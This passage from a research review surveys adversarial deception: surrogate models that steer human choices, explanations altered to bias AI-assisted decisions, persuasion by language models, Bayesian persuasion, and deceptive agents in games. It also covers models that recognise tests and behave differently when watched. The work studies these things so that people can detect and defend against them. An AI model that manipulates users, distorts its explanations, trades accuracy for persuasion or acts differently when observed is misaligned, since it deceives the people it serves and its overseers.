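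The experiments on category judgements provide little evidence on that point. Zhou and Firestone distinguish between looking like something and appearing to be that thing, as a cloud can look like a dog without anyone taking it for one. A participant with nine buttons can't express the difference, because she would press "crab" both for a convincing crab and for a dog with obviously added crab-like markings. Gaziv and colleagues asked only for the best category, so their 60% includes both kinds of answer. To separate them, an experiment would also have to ask whether the photograph looked genuine.

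## Steering human choices and opinions

An attacker has to predict more about a person who makes a series of choices, or discusses a political question for ten minutes, than about someone who glances at a photograph. The attacker has to know how the person learns from results, how much weight they give to advice, or which arguments will change their mind. The attacker can still fit a surrogate model to recorded behaviour and use it to compute the attack, as with an image classifier.

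### An adversary trained on a model of human choice

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, built such attacks in three steps:

1. Record people doing a task under ordinary conditions, and train a recurrent neural network to predict each person's next action. This kind of network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary of it, called its internal state.
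2. Freeze the network and train a second program, the adversary, against it. The adversary controls part of the task, such as which choices pay, and learns by trial and error which settings produce the behaviour the researchers want.
3. Run the adversary on new people.

The network serves as a surrogate for people, because the adversary went through as many as 900,000 rounds of training and could not have been trained on people directly. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019) had already used such networks in *Models that learn how humans learn* to imitate the choices of people with and without depression.

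In the first task, people repeatedly chose between two squares on a screen and saw a smiley face, worth one cent, when their choice earned a reward. Before each choice, the adversary set whether each square would carry a reward. Its goal was to make people choose one square, the target, as often as possible. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it could not assign more rewards to the target.

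Dezfouli and colleagues trained the surrogate on records of 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others. They also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a simple algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each option's value, and then tested each adversary on the other's target.

| Adversary built for | Tested on | Trials on which the target was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| People | Surrogate for people | 76.4% |
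| People | 157 new people | 70% |
| People | Q-learning | 55.2% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 73.4% |
| Q-learning | Surrogate for people | 58.1% |

If people would choose each square half the time under equal rewards, the adversary moved the surrogate for people by 26.4 percentage points and real people by 20, so about three-quarters of the effect transferred. Using the wrong model of the learner reduced the effect much more, as the adversary built for Q-learning moved that surrogate by only 8.1 points. The 50% baseline is an assumption, because the comparison did not include a group of people who received randomly placed rewards.

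### What the adversary learned about habits

The adversary worked mainly by controlling which rewards people saw. It assigned rewards to the target when the person would probably choose it, and to the other square when she would probably not choose that one. Suppose that in 100 trials she chooses the target 70 times and the other square 30 times. If she collects 20 of the target's 25 rewards and 3 of the other square's 25, she is rewarded on about 29% of her target choices and 10% of her other choices, although each square had a reward on 25% of the trials.

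Dezfouli and colleagues ran the adversary against the surrogate to see how it steered choices toward the target. In one run, it began with an unbroken series of rewards on the target. Once the preference had formed, the adversary maintained it with occasional rewards and saved the rest for later. If the simulated player tried the other square, the adversary briefly rewarded the target more often. Another simulated player tended to return to the target after one unrewarded try elsewhere. The adversary exploited this by placing a reward on the other square just after each try, when the player had already left it.

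The second task tested whether people could withhold a response. In each of 350 trials, they had to press the space bar if they saw the common shape and do nothing if they saw the rare one, which appeared in 10% of trials. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and its surrogate was trained on data from 770 people who had seen random orders. People made 9.5 errors on average when the order was random, while the 139 people who faced the adversary averaged 11.7. Anyone who made 32 or more errors was excluded from both groups, so the result applies to fairly attentive people.

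People were more likely to press the bar by mistake late in the task, so the adversary put more of the rare shapes near the end. It did not put them all there, probably because people would have stayed alert if the rare shapes had all come close together.

In the third task, a person played ten rounds as an investor, receiving 20 units of money each round and choosing how much to send to a trustee. The experimenter tripled the amount sent, and the trustee chose how much to return. Dezfouli and colleagues first recorded 232 people playing with a trustee that repaid at random. People generally invested more after a generous repayment, and the adversary, playing as the trustee, learned to exploit this. When trained to earn as much as possible, it repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. Tested on 209 people, it earned significantly more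 than the random trustee had.

The same method worked for a second adversary whose goal was harmless: to leave both players with equal earnings. It also encouraged high investment with early repayments, but later returned amounts in proportion to what the investor had sent. In a test with 155 people, it left a smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the random trustee or the profit-seeking adversary.

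These tasks involve different amounts of deception. The trustee's early repayments suggest that later ones will follow, much as a swindler pays out on small sums before taking a large one. In the choice task, people may have falsely believed that the target option paid better. The errors in the response task are lapses of attention and don't require a false belief. Dezfouli and colleagues recorded only actions, so their results show that the steering succeeded but not what people believed.

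### A model of people in general

The surrogate had the same parameters for everybody. In the choice and trust tasks, the adversary also tracked each person's actions through the network's internal state, so it could respond to their recent choices without knowing anything else about them. In the response task, it did not receive this information. No task compared the adversary with and without this information, so the experiments don't show how much it helped.

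Some people may be easier to steer than others, and their ordinary behaviour may reveal this. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues fitted very small networks to behaviour in the choice task and the response task. They report a correlation of −0.60 between susceptibility and a measure of each person's starting preferences, and describe 36% of people as resistant. If they measured susceptibility as the change from those starting preferences, some of the correlation is automatic, because people who start further from the target have further to move.

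A surrogate trained on ordinary play may also predict people poorly once an adversary creates unusual sequences of results, just as the model of a macaque's neurons predicted poorly when pictures were altered. Dezfouli and colleagues kept their networks small to limit this problem. They suggest retraining the surrogate on people's responses to the adversary and repeating the process until the attack works.

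### Altering the reasons an AI gives for its advice

People increasingly make decisions with advice from an AI system, which may show how much each feature of the case counted for or against its recommendation. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, changed only these explanations, not the recommendation.

Li and Yin used four tasks, in which participants judged whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a text was biased, or whether a text was toxic. For each task, the researchers recorded the decisions of 42 to 80 people and trained a small neural network, *H*, to predict them from the case, *x*, the AI's recommendation, *m*, and the explanation, *e*. The networks predicted 65% to 79% of decisions correctly.

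To steer someone towards a decision *t*, the attacker looks for the altered explanation *e*′ that minimises

ℓ(*t*, *H*(*x*, *m*, *e*′)),

subject to the condition that the numbers in *e*′ still add up to support for *m*. He can follow the gradient, as in an attack on an image classifier, but through a surrogate for the person. He doesn't need access to the AI model that gives the advice.

Suppose the AI correctly predicts that a woman earns more than $50,000, and its explanation assigns +0.4 to her education, +0.3 to her occupation and −0.1 to her working hours. An attacker who wants the participant to disagree might change these to +0.2, +0.1 and −0.2. The total is still positive, so the explanation fits the prediction, but the case for it now looks weak.

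Li and Yin chose target decisions that would make people's judgments unfair. In the income task, for instance, they steered participants towards "high" for men and "low" for women. Between 59 and 92 people saw each kind of explanation in each task, and each person judged 15 cases. The comparison groups saw unaltered explanations from two standard methods, LIME and SHAP.

To measure unfairness, Li and Yin compared how often people made false positive and false negative errors about the two groups. With altered explanations, the gap in false positives (such as calling a low earner a high earner) was significantly larger in the income and reoffending tasks, as was the gap in false negatives in the bias task. The toxicity task showed only a marginal difference in false positives. These results show that altered explanations can shift decisions, but not how much the behaviour model contributed.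 To measure that, the researchers would have had to include explanations altered without the model, for example by exaggerating whatever favoured the wanted answer.

Li and Yin conclude that people generally failed to notice anything wrong with the altered explanations. They asked participants to rate the explanations' usefulness, transparency and other qualities on five-point scales, and found few differences. The main exception was the toxicity task, where people who saw altered explanations trusted the AI significantly less than those who saw LIME's. The study gives no detection rate because it did not ask participants to pick out altered explanations.

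People may also have had little to notice, because genuine explanations can look odd too. In the income task, the sum of LIME's numbers correlated with the AI's predictions at only 0.41, compared with 0.57 for the altered explanations. Explanations altered to help people made them significantly more accurate in three of the four tasks, and again their ratings did not differ significantly.

Changing the AI's explanation instead of its advice may also help an attacker, because people who notice bad advice may stop following it. In *Position*, Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2025) argue that this reaction limits what attacks on AI advisers can achieve, and that attackers can do more with a few well-timed errors than with many. Their evidence for the timing comes from simulations. They searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with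 human factors such as trust.

### Adding personal data

An attacker who knows a reader's age, politics or personality can choose arguments to suit that reader. In principle, this knowledge can't make the attacker less persuasive, because he can always send the message he would have sent to anybody. For this reason, the 2024 survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* argues that researchers should ask which kind of tailoring helps and by how much. In practice, a message based on a poor guess about what appeals to someone may be less persuasive than a generic one.

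A much-discussed experiment appeared to show a large benefit from giving a persuader personal facts about the target. In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Half of the opponents received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

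People's odds of agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher when the opponent was GPT-4 with their personal data than when it was a human without the data. For GPT-4 without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher than for the human, a difference that was not statistically significant. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a survey that discussed the experiment before its journal publication, inferred that personalisation was crucial. But finding a significant effect in one condition and not in the other doesn't show that the two effects differ significantly.

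Comparing the two versions of GPT-4 isolates the effect of personal data. The data raised the estimated odds by 48.7%, which the original article reported as significant (p = 0.04) because of a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) gives a p-value of 0.07 and a 95% confidence interval from −2.9% to +127.6%. The experiment is therefore compatible with anything from no benefit to more than double the odds. For human opponents, the estimated effect of personal data was negative but not significant.

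Other researchers have compared tailored and untailored messages from language models:

- Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, matched messages to readers' psychological profiles.
- Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, matched political adverts to personality.
- Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, gave GPT-4 data about each reader and had it write a political message on the spot.
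- Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared customised messages, interactive ones and a generic one on controversial issues in the United States.
- Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people in Britain and 19 language models.

| Study | What the model knew | Outcome | Effect of adding the data |
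|---|---|---|---|
| Matz and colleagues | Psychological profile | Influence of a message | Significant gain |
| Simchon and colleagues | Personality | Perceived persuasiveness of an advert | Small gain |
| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographic data | Political opinion after a message | No significant difference |
| Argyle and colleagues | Personal characteristics | Political opinion after a message | No clear gain |
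| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Agreement after a debate | Odds up 48.7%, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Initial opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine other facts | Agreement after a conversation, in points out of 100 | Gain of 0.43 points |

### Why the studies differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in the studies' precision. The estimate of 0.43 points has a 95% confidence interval from 0.22 to 0.64, so the benefit is probably real but very small. On the five-point scale that Salvi and colleagues used, it would be less than 0.02. A study with 150 debates for each version of GPT-4 could not detect an effect that small, and its wide interval does not rule one out. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024), in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, agree that their result does not show that personalisation is ineffective, because they tested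 only one model and one way of prompting it.

The headline figures also measure different things. The 81.2% figure compares a machine that has personal data with a person who has none, so it combines the effect of the data with any advantage the machine already had. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a later study led by Hackenburg, also compares AI systems with people. Such a comparison can show that the systems are persuasive, but not what personal data add.

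The positive results at the top of the table come from messages matched to personality, while the null results for single political messages come from studies that used other personal data. Personality may be a better guide than age or party to what someone finds appealing. The outcome measured may also matter, because a reader can rate an advert as persuasive when its tone suits her without changing her mind about the candidate. No study in the table varied the kind of data and the kind of outcome separately, so it is hard to choose between these explanations.

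Knowing about a person in advance may matter less in a conversation, because a model without personal data can still read the person's objections and answer them. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people exchanged about seven messages with the model on average, and conversations with GPT-4o changed opinions 41% more than a 200-word message from the same model. The chance to answer objections may explain part of this difference, but the conversations also contained more material. Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction.

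Knowledge of people in general sometimes helped more than knowledge of the individual. Hackenburg and colleagues used 56,283 conversations to train a reward model, which predicts how much a reply will change someone's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least twelve replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Dezfouli and colleagues used a similar method, in which a surrogate for the audience guides what the system sends. Choosing replies with the reward model added 2.32 points for openly available models, but only 0.63 for models that companies had already trained extensively, which was not much more than personal data added. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence added 2.29 points over a basic instruction to be persuasive.

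### Changed opinions and false beliefs

A rise in agreement with a statement is evidence of persuasion but not, by itself, of deception. Someone who changes her opinion about school uniforms after reading accurate evidence has not made a mistake, and many political statements have no correct answer to check her opinion against.

Hackenburg and colleagues used language models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims made by the models they studied. The training and prompting methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. A developer who selects replies only for their effect on opinion may therefore end up with a system that misleads people, even without asking for falsehoods. The study measured the accuracy of the claims and people's agreement with political statements, but it did not report how many people believed a particular false claim afterwards.

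None of the other studies of tailored messages reports a direct measure of false belief either. Li and Yin came closest, because their participants judged checkable facts, such as a person's income. But they reported differences in error rates between groups, not how often participants gave the particular wrong answer the attacker wanted. They also did not ask what participants believed about the AI's reasons, which the explanations misrepresented. An experiment on deception could ask people before and after the message how likely a specific false statement is to be true, and compare the change with that of a control group.

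Phishing, in which an attacker poses as a trusted sender to obtain a password or a payment, fits the definition of deception better than political persuasion does. Personal details about the target make the sender of a phishing message seem genuine, whereas in a debate they help the attacker choose an argument.

Suppose a woman receives a message that claims to come from her bank and names the right one. If she thinks a stranger would guess her bank one time in ten, and the bank would always name itself correctly, the correct name multiplies her odds that the message is genuine by ten. If she assumes any stranger could look up her bank, the name barely changes those odds. The attacker therefore needs to know both her bank and what she thinks a stranger could find out.

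A controlled trial of tailored phishing would send the same false story with and without personal details, and count how many people entered a password. Counting clicks instead would include people who opened the link out of curiosity or to check it. Comparing a carefully researched message with ordinary bulk spam would overstate the value of the details, because the story and the quality of the writing would also differ.

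## When the target reasons about the deceiver

The woman with the message from her bank had to judge how likely a stranger would be to send the same one. Most of the machines described so far, including image classifiers and a power grid's residual alarm, don't take account of who might have produced their input. When a target does consider who produced the evidence and why, the attacker also has to predict what the target thinks of him.

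### The prosecutor and the judge

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) calculate how far a persuader can influence a target who knows exactly what the persuader is doing. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict every defendant. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants the right verdict, so she convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor has to report the result of his investigation honestly, but he chooses which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call. He can therefore choose how often the investigation incriminates an innocent person.

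If the judge took every accusation at face value, the prosecutor could win every case with an investigation that accuses everybody. If she understands the investigation and it always finds the truth, she convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best against a judge who understands the investigation by choosing one that accuses all the guilty defendants and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it accuses 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. An accusation then raises the judge's probability of guilt to exactly 50%, which is enough for her to convict. She convicts all 60 accused, although she knows that 70 of the 100 defendants are innocent.

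Her beliefs are still right on average. She gives 60% of defendants a 50% probability of guilt and the rest a probability of zero, and 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The same is true of any investigation that she understands, and this limits what the prosecutor can achieve. Let *p* be the prior probability of guilt, *t* her threshold and *q* the share of defendants she convicts. Her belief is at least *t* when she convicts and at least zero when she acquits, so her average belief is at least *qt*. Since the average has to equal *p*,

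*q* ≤ *p*/*t*.

With a prior probability of guilt of 0.3 and a conviction threshold of 0.5, a judge would convict at most 60% of defendants. A judge who required 90% certainty would convict at most a third.

The judge convicts 30 innocent people, but she correctly believes that half the people she convicts are innocent. The prosecutor can make her beliefs wrong on average only by using a different investigation from the one she expects.

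| Investigation the judge expects | Investigation the prosecutor uses | Her belief after an accusation | Defendants convicted | Share of those convicted who are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuses only the guilty | Accuses everybody | 100% | 100% | 30% |
| Accuses the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | The one she expects | 50% | 60% | 50% |
| Accuses the guilty and 3/7 of the innocent | Accuses everybody | 50% | 100% | 30% |
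| Accuses everybody | Accuses everybody | 30% | None | None convicted |

If the prosecutor could secretly change the investigation, a judge who understood his motives would expect him to accuse everybody, and she would ignore him. Kamenica and Gentzkow therefore assume that he can commit to an investigation she can observe. Their examples of such commitments are legal duties of disclosure and public registers of medical trials. They also prove that a sender who can't commit gains no more than one who can, so the 60% limit also applies to a prosecutor who can't commit, provided the judge correctly anticipates his strategy.

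### What a wrong model of the judge costs

An accusation from the best investigation leaves the judge exactly at her threshold for conviction, so the investigation fails completely if the prosecutor underestimates that threshold even slightly. Suppose he designs it for a threshold of 50%, but she requires a 60% probability of guilt. An accusation leaves her at 50%, and she never convicts. An investigation designed for 60% accuses two in seven of the innocent defendants and leads her to convict 50% of all defendants. If her threshold turns out to be 50%, this design still produces a 50% conviction rate, only ten percentage points below the best possible result. The prosecutor should therefore design for the lower threshold only if he is more than five-sixths sure of it.

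The seller in the opening example had a similar reason to aim past the buyer's threshold. Stronger evidence has a drawback for the prosecutor, however, because he can make each accusation more convincing only by accusing fewer innocent people. Robertson finds a similar asymmetry in a model of a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict. The prosecutor can benefit from persuasion even if this aversion is extreme, but only if he does not underestimate it.

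A mistake about the judge's prior can hurt the prosecutor just as much. If she thinks that only 20% of defendants are guilty, an accusation from the original investigation raises her belief in a defendant's guilt to 37%, and she acquits. To raise it to 50%, the prosecutor can accuse only a quarter of the innocent defendants. If 30% of defendants are actually guilty, she will then convict 47.5% of all defendants.

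The prosecutor doesn't need to know the true rate of guilt to design this investigation, because only the judge's prior and threshold enter the calculation. An early draft of *Persuasion without Priors* (2022) makes the more general point that a sender who knows how easy the receiver is to persuade loses nothing by not knowing how likely the good state is.

Economists have proposed several strategies for a sender who is unsure what the receiver believes. In *Persuasion with Unknown Beliefs*, Kosterina (2022) assumes that the sender plans for the prior belief that would be worst for him, and finds that he hedges by trying to win approval in more states of the world. In *Persuasion without Priors*, Parakhonyak and Sobolev (2025) have him minimise his largest possible loss compared with a fully informed sender. In their model, a little uncertainty makes him more truthful, but greater uncertainty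 may lead him to lie more often than a fully informed sender would. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (Rosenthal, 2025), the sender observes the choices of a population with the same preferences as the receiver, and considers every prior that could explain those choices.

Small errors usually do little harm if the sender allows for them. If the prosecutor knows only that the threshold is between 49% and 51%, he can design for 51% and still win convictions in 58.8% of cases. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, prove that persuasion is robust in this sense except in special cases.

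In one of those cases, a job candidate values a long-term contract at 1 and a short-term one at 0.1. He has a 50% chance of being qualified. If he is qualified, the recruiter is almost indifferent between the two contracts. If she is exactly indifferent and decides ties in his favour, he can reveal the truth and get an average of 0.5. If she prefers the short-term contract even slightly, he gets less than 0.1. The prosecutor can correct for a small error by making his evidence stronger, but the candidate can't, because even proof that he is qualified would not get him the long-term contract.

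### Depth of mentalising

The judge understands the prosecutor's whole strategy. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*, simulate targets that can't understand the strategy they face because their depth of mentalising is too low. They number the levels from −1:

- An agent at level −1 reacts to what happens and has no model of the other player.
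- An agent at level 0 assumes that the other player is at level −1, and works out what it wants from what it does.
- An agent at level 1 assumes that the other player is at level 0. It can predict what that player will conclude from its own actions, so it can plan a deception.
- An agent at level 2 assumes that the other player is at level 1, so it can see through such a plan.

In these models, an agent can't represent a player that reasons one level deeper than itself. If a level-0 agent tried to model a level-1 player, it would have to include that player's model of the level-0 agent. It would then contain a complete copy of itself, which would contain another copy, and so on without end. The hierarchy avoids this regress by starting with an agent that models nobody and having each higher agent model only the level below its own.

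As a result, the true explanation isn't among the level-0 agent's hypotheses. Bayes' rule divides probability only among the hypotheses an agent already has, so more evidence can't lead it to the right one. This limit is a property of the models, and a person who grew suspicious might think harder. Alon and colleagues mention thinking harder as a possible response, but warn that it could become a resource-intensive arms race.

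### How the deeper player plants a false belief

Alon and colleagues' main example is a repeated ultimatum game. In each of twelve rounds, a proposer receives one unit of money and offers the responder a share of it, in multiples of a tenth. If the responder accepts, they divide the money as proposed. If it refuses, neither gets anything.

The responder is at level 0 and considers three kinds of proposer. One makes random offers. The other two start near zero and raise their offers after a refusal, but one insists on keeping at least 10% of the money and the other at least 50%. The responder therefore gains by refusing low offers from these two. Refusing a random proposer doesn't lead to better offers, so the responder's best policy is to accept whatever that proposer offers.

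A level-1 proposer exploits this by pretending to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which the two calculating types would be very unlikely to make. The responder concludes that the offers are random and stops refusing them. The proposer then cuts its offers sharply.

The low offers don't correct the mistake, because a random proposer would make each of the eleven possible offers with probability 1/11, so a long run of low offers is as likely as any other sequence of the same length. The proposers kept 40% to 70% more than the responder expected, depending on the minimum share they wanted.

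The second example is a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players play one of two games, chosen at random, for twelve rounds. In each round, one player chooses a row while the other chooses a column. The table shows how much the column player pays the row player.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
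| Game 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The row player may know which game they are playing, but the column player doesn't, and neither sees the payments until the end. A simple row player who knows the game picks the row with the higher average, which is the top row in game 1 and the bottom row in game 2. When a level-0 column player sees the top row, it infers game 1, chooses the middle column and pays nothing.

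In game 1, a level-1 row player can start with the bottom row. The column player then mistakenly infers that they are playing game 2 and chooses the left column, which would lose it nothing in game 2 but loses it 4 points in game 1. The gap between the two players' payoffs averaged 7 points, close to the maximum of 8.

A level-2 column player expects this bluff. It infers from the row player's choice of the bottom row that they are in game 1, so it chooses the right column and wins 2. The level-1 row player can't represent an opponent that sees through the bluff, so it attributes these choices to random error and keeps losing. Whether the bluff succeeds depends on whether the row player is right about its opponent's level.

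### Noticing behaviour that fits no model

A target can notice that something is wrong without working out what the deceiver is doing. If a random proposer's offers average half a unit, the responder should receive about 6 units in twelve rounds, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. A total of 2 units would be more than three and a half standard deviations below that. Bayes' rule may still favour the random proposer, because it only compares the three hypotheses with each other and doesn't test whether any of them fits well.

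Alon and colleagues therefore add an anomaly test, similar in purpose to the residual alarms of state estimators and the statistical detectors that screen inputs to classifiers. The test has two parts:

1. The behaviour check asks whether the opponent's actions are typical of each type the agent knows. If a type's actions are independent of each other, the check compares how often each action occurs with how often it should. If they depend on earlier rounds, the agent simulates many sequences and compresses them with gzip, a common file-compression program. A sequence is suspicious if it compresses much more or much less than the simulated ones. For example, a run of identical low offers compresses too well to be random.
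2. The reward check simulates how much the agent should have earned against each type, and asks whether its actual total falls within the expected range.

An agent permanently rules out any type that fails either check. Once no types remain, it concludes that its opponent is outside its model and stops acting on its beliefs. In the ultimatum game, it then refuses every later offer, which leaves both players with nothing. In the zero-sum game, it chooses the option with the best worst-case result.

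Refusing every offer also hurts the responder, so the threat is useful mainly as a deterrent. A level-1 proposer can simulate the responder, including the test and the retaliation, and predict that greed would leave it with nothing for the rest of the game. A proposer that didn't know about the test would trigger it, and both players would lose. The defence therefore works best against an attacker with an accurate model of the target.

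At one setting of the test, the ratio of the proposer's income to the responder's fell by more than 40%. The proposers still pretended to be random, but they varied their offers and gave the responder enough to pass the reward check. The proposer that insisted on keeping half the money played only when the test was lenient, because a stricter test would have required offers it didn't consider worthwhile.

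In the zero-sum game, the test protected the level-1 row player from the level-2 column player. Once the row player noticed that its opponent's choices were not typical of level 0, it switched to the row with the best worst-case result, which is also the row an honest player would choose. The column player then chose the column where it lost nothing, and both players scored zero in those rounds.

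### Deceiving within the limits of the test

A deceiver that knows the test can calculate how much it can keep without triggering the alarm. Suppose the reward check raises an alarm after twelve rounds if the responder's total is below what 90% of random proposers would have given it. That limit is about 4.6 units, so the deceiver can keep 7.4 of the 12 units, compared with the 6 that a random proposer would keep on average. If the responder reduces the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, the limit falls to about 3.5 units and the deceiver can keep 8.5. The test therefore reduces the deceiver's gain without eliminating it, much as the alarm in the three-meter example limited how far an attacker with a wrong model could move the estimate.

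Stricter settings also cost the responder money when the proposer really is random, because the responder mistakes ordinary variation for deception and refuses offers from a proposer that will never respond to the punishment. Alon and colleagues tried 25 combinations of settings and found none that was best against every proposer. Some combinations more than halved the responder's reward against the deceiver that wanted only a small share. The paper's text and algorithm are inconsistent about which values of one parameter make the reward check stricter, so the exact settings are less reliable than the general trade-off.

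The threat also no longer deters the deceiver in the last round, because the target has nothing left to withhold. Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a defence should account for a possible betrayal in that round.

All these results come from simulations in which the deceiver knew exactly how its target reasoned and at what threshold it would raise an alarm. A deceiver unsure of the threshold would probably have to stay further from it and take less. The test can also raise a false alarm when the agent has the wrong expectations about an honest partner. As designed, the reward check also raises an alarm when a partner is unexpectedly generous. Alon and colleagues suggest that a similar mechanism might contribute to paranoia in people.

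### Learning to deceive in a hidden-role game

*Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser, 2022) describes agents that had to learn how others would interpret their actions. They played Rescue the General, which resembles party games such as Werewolf, where players hide which side they are on. Four blue soldiers try to drag a general to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. One red soldier tries to find and kill him, and one green player cuts wood. Only the red player can see nearby players' roles. The players can't talk, so the blue and green players have to infer roles from how everyone moves and shoots.

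The researchers gave some red players an extra reward for actions that would make their true role seem less likely. The reward for an action *a* is −log ρ, where

ρ = π_red(*a*) / Σ π_z(*a*)*P*(*z*).

Here π_z(*a*) is the probability that a player with role *z* would take action *a*, and *P*(*z*) is the probability that an observer currently assigns to role *z*. The sum runs over all roles. By Bayes' rule, ρ is the factor by which seeing the action multiplies the observer's probability that the player is red.

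Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that a player is red. In this position, a red player would shoot 80% of the time and any other player 10% of the time. Shooting therefore raises the observer's probability to 67% (ρ = 3.3), and the red player loses reward. A red player would walk away 10% of the time and any other player 40% of the time, so walking away lowers the probability to 6% (ρ = 0.29) and the red player earns a bonus.

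The calculation also depends on what the observer knows, because shooting towards the general gives the red player away only if the observer knows that the red player can see the general. Each agent therefore had to learn to predict what others thought it could see and how they would interpret its actions.

By the end of training, blue players gave other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617 when the red player had the extra reward and 0.707 when it did not. A blue player who relied only on the number of players in each role would average 0.659. Aitchison and colleagues conclude that the deceptive red players left the blue team worse informed than if it had seen nothing. However, the 95% confidence intervals, ±0.08 and ±0.07, overlap and both include 0.659, so the evidence for their conclusion is weak.

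The deception did little to help the red player win. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, on a scale where a rescue scores −10 and killing the general scores 10. The blue team took longer to learn a winning strategy but eventually did as well as before.

Without the extra reward, red players did not learn to deceive, but green players did. The researchers suspect that red players had begun to pass themselves off as green, so green players had to hide their own role to avoid being shot by the blue team.

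### Tests that a model may recognise

People who test AI models often place them in invented situations, for instance to see whether an agent would misuse its access to private files. The tester is then the deceiver and the model the target, because the tester wants the model to treat the situation as real. If the model recognises the test, the result may not show how it would behave in ordinary use.

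A test can make a model seem better or worse behaved than it is, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a benchmark that measures how well models recognise tests. A model may behave well because it infers that someone is testing it, or badly because it infers that its actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Suppose a model would misbehave in 10% of real situations but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises 70% of tests, the tester will see it misbehave in only 3% of them overall.

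*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (August 2026) used linear probes, simple classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input, to distinguish test prompts from prompts in ordinary use. In each of six models, the probe at the best layer had an AUROC above 0.7, meaning that, given one prompt of each kind, it would rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The models' activations therefore contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt, but this does not show that the models use it when they decide what to do.

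A tester also needs to know which details reveal the test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) reports that larger models rely less on a prompt's format and more on its context to recognize tests. Formatting a test like an ordinary request may therefore work on a small model, but a larger one may still detect the test if the situation is implausible.

The evidence on how recognising a test affects behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments by Abdelnabi and Salem in which altering models' awareness of being tested changed their behaviour, though the size and direction of the change differed between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' statements that they were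 being tested had little effect on their behaviour. It also cites Nayan and colleagues, who found that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that recognises a test has changed its behaviour.

Testers with access to a model's internals can also change the target instead of making the staged situation more convincing. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during the test as it did with real users. Outside testers usually can't do this. *A Calibrated Instrument* also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

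## Defence by making the target harder to mislead

The anomaly test of Alon and colleagues deters a deceiver only if he knows about it. Other defences are meant to work whatever the attacker knows. Their designers assume that he has a perfect model of the target but is limited in some other way, such as in how far he can alter a picture or how many sensor readings he controls. They then try to build a target that such an attacker can't mislead, or can mislead only slightly.

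### Training against the worst allowed change

Adversarial training, or training on attacked inputs, has a compact formula. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, look for the parameters *w* that achieve

min over *w* of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ℓ(*y*, *x* + δ, *w*) ].

The inner maximum is an untargeted attack within the budget. The outer minimum chooses the parameters that keep this worst-case loss low on average. In practice, training alternates between the two:

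1. Take a batch of labelled pictures.
2. Run several rounds of PGD against the network in its current state to find a harmful change to each picture.
3. Adjust the parameters to lower the loss on the changed pictures.
4. Repeat with new pictures, because changes that fooled the old parameters may not fool the new ones.

The simulated attacker in step 2 has the exact parameters, so the defence doesn't depend on keeping them secret. But PGD may miss the worst change, so the training doesn't prove that every allowed change will fail to mislead the target.

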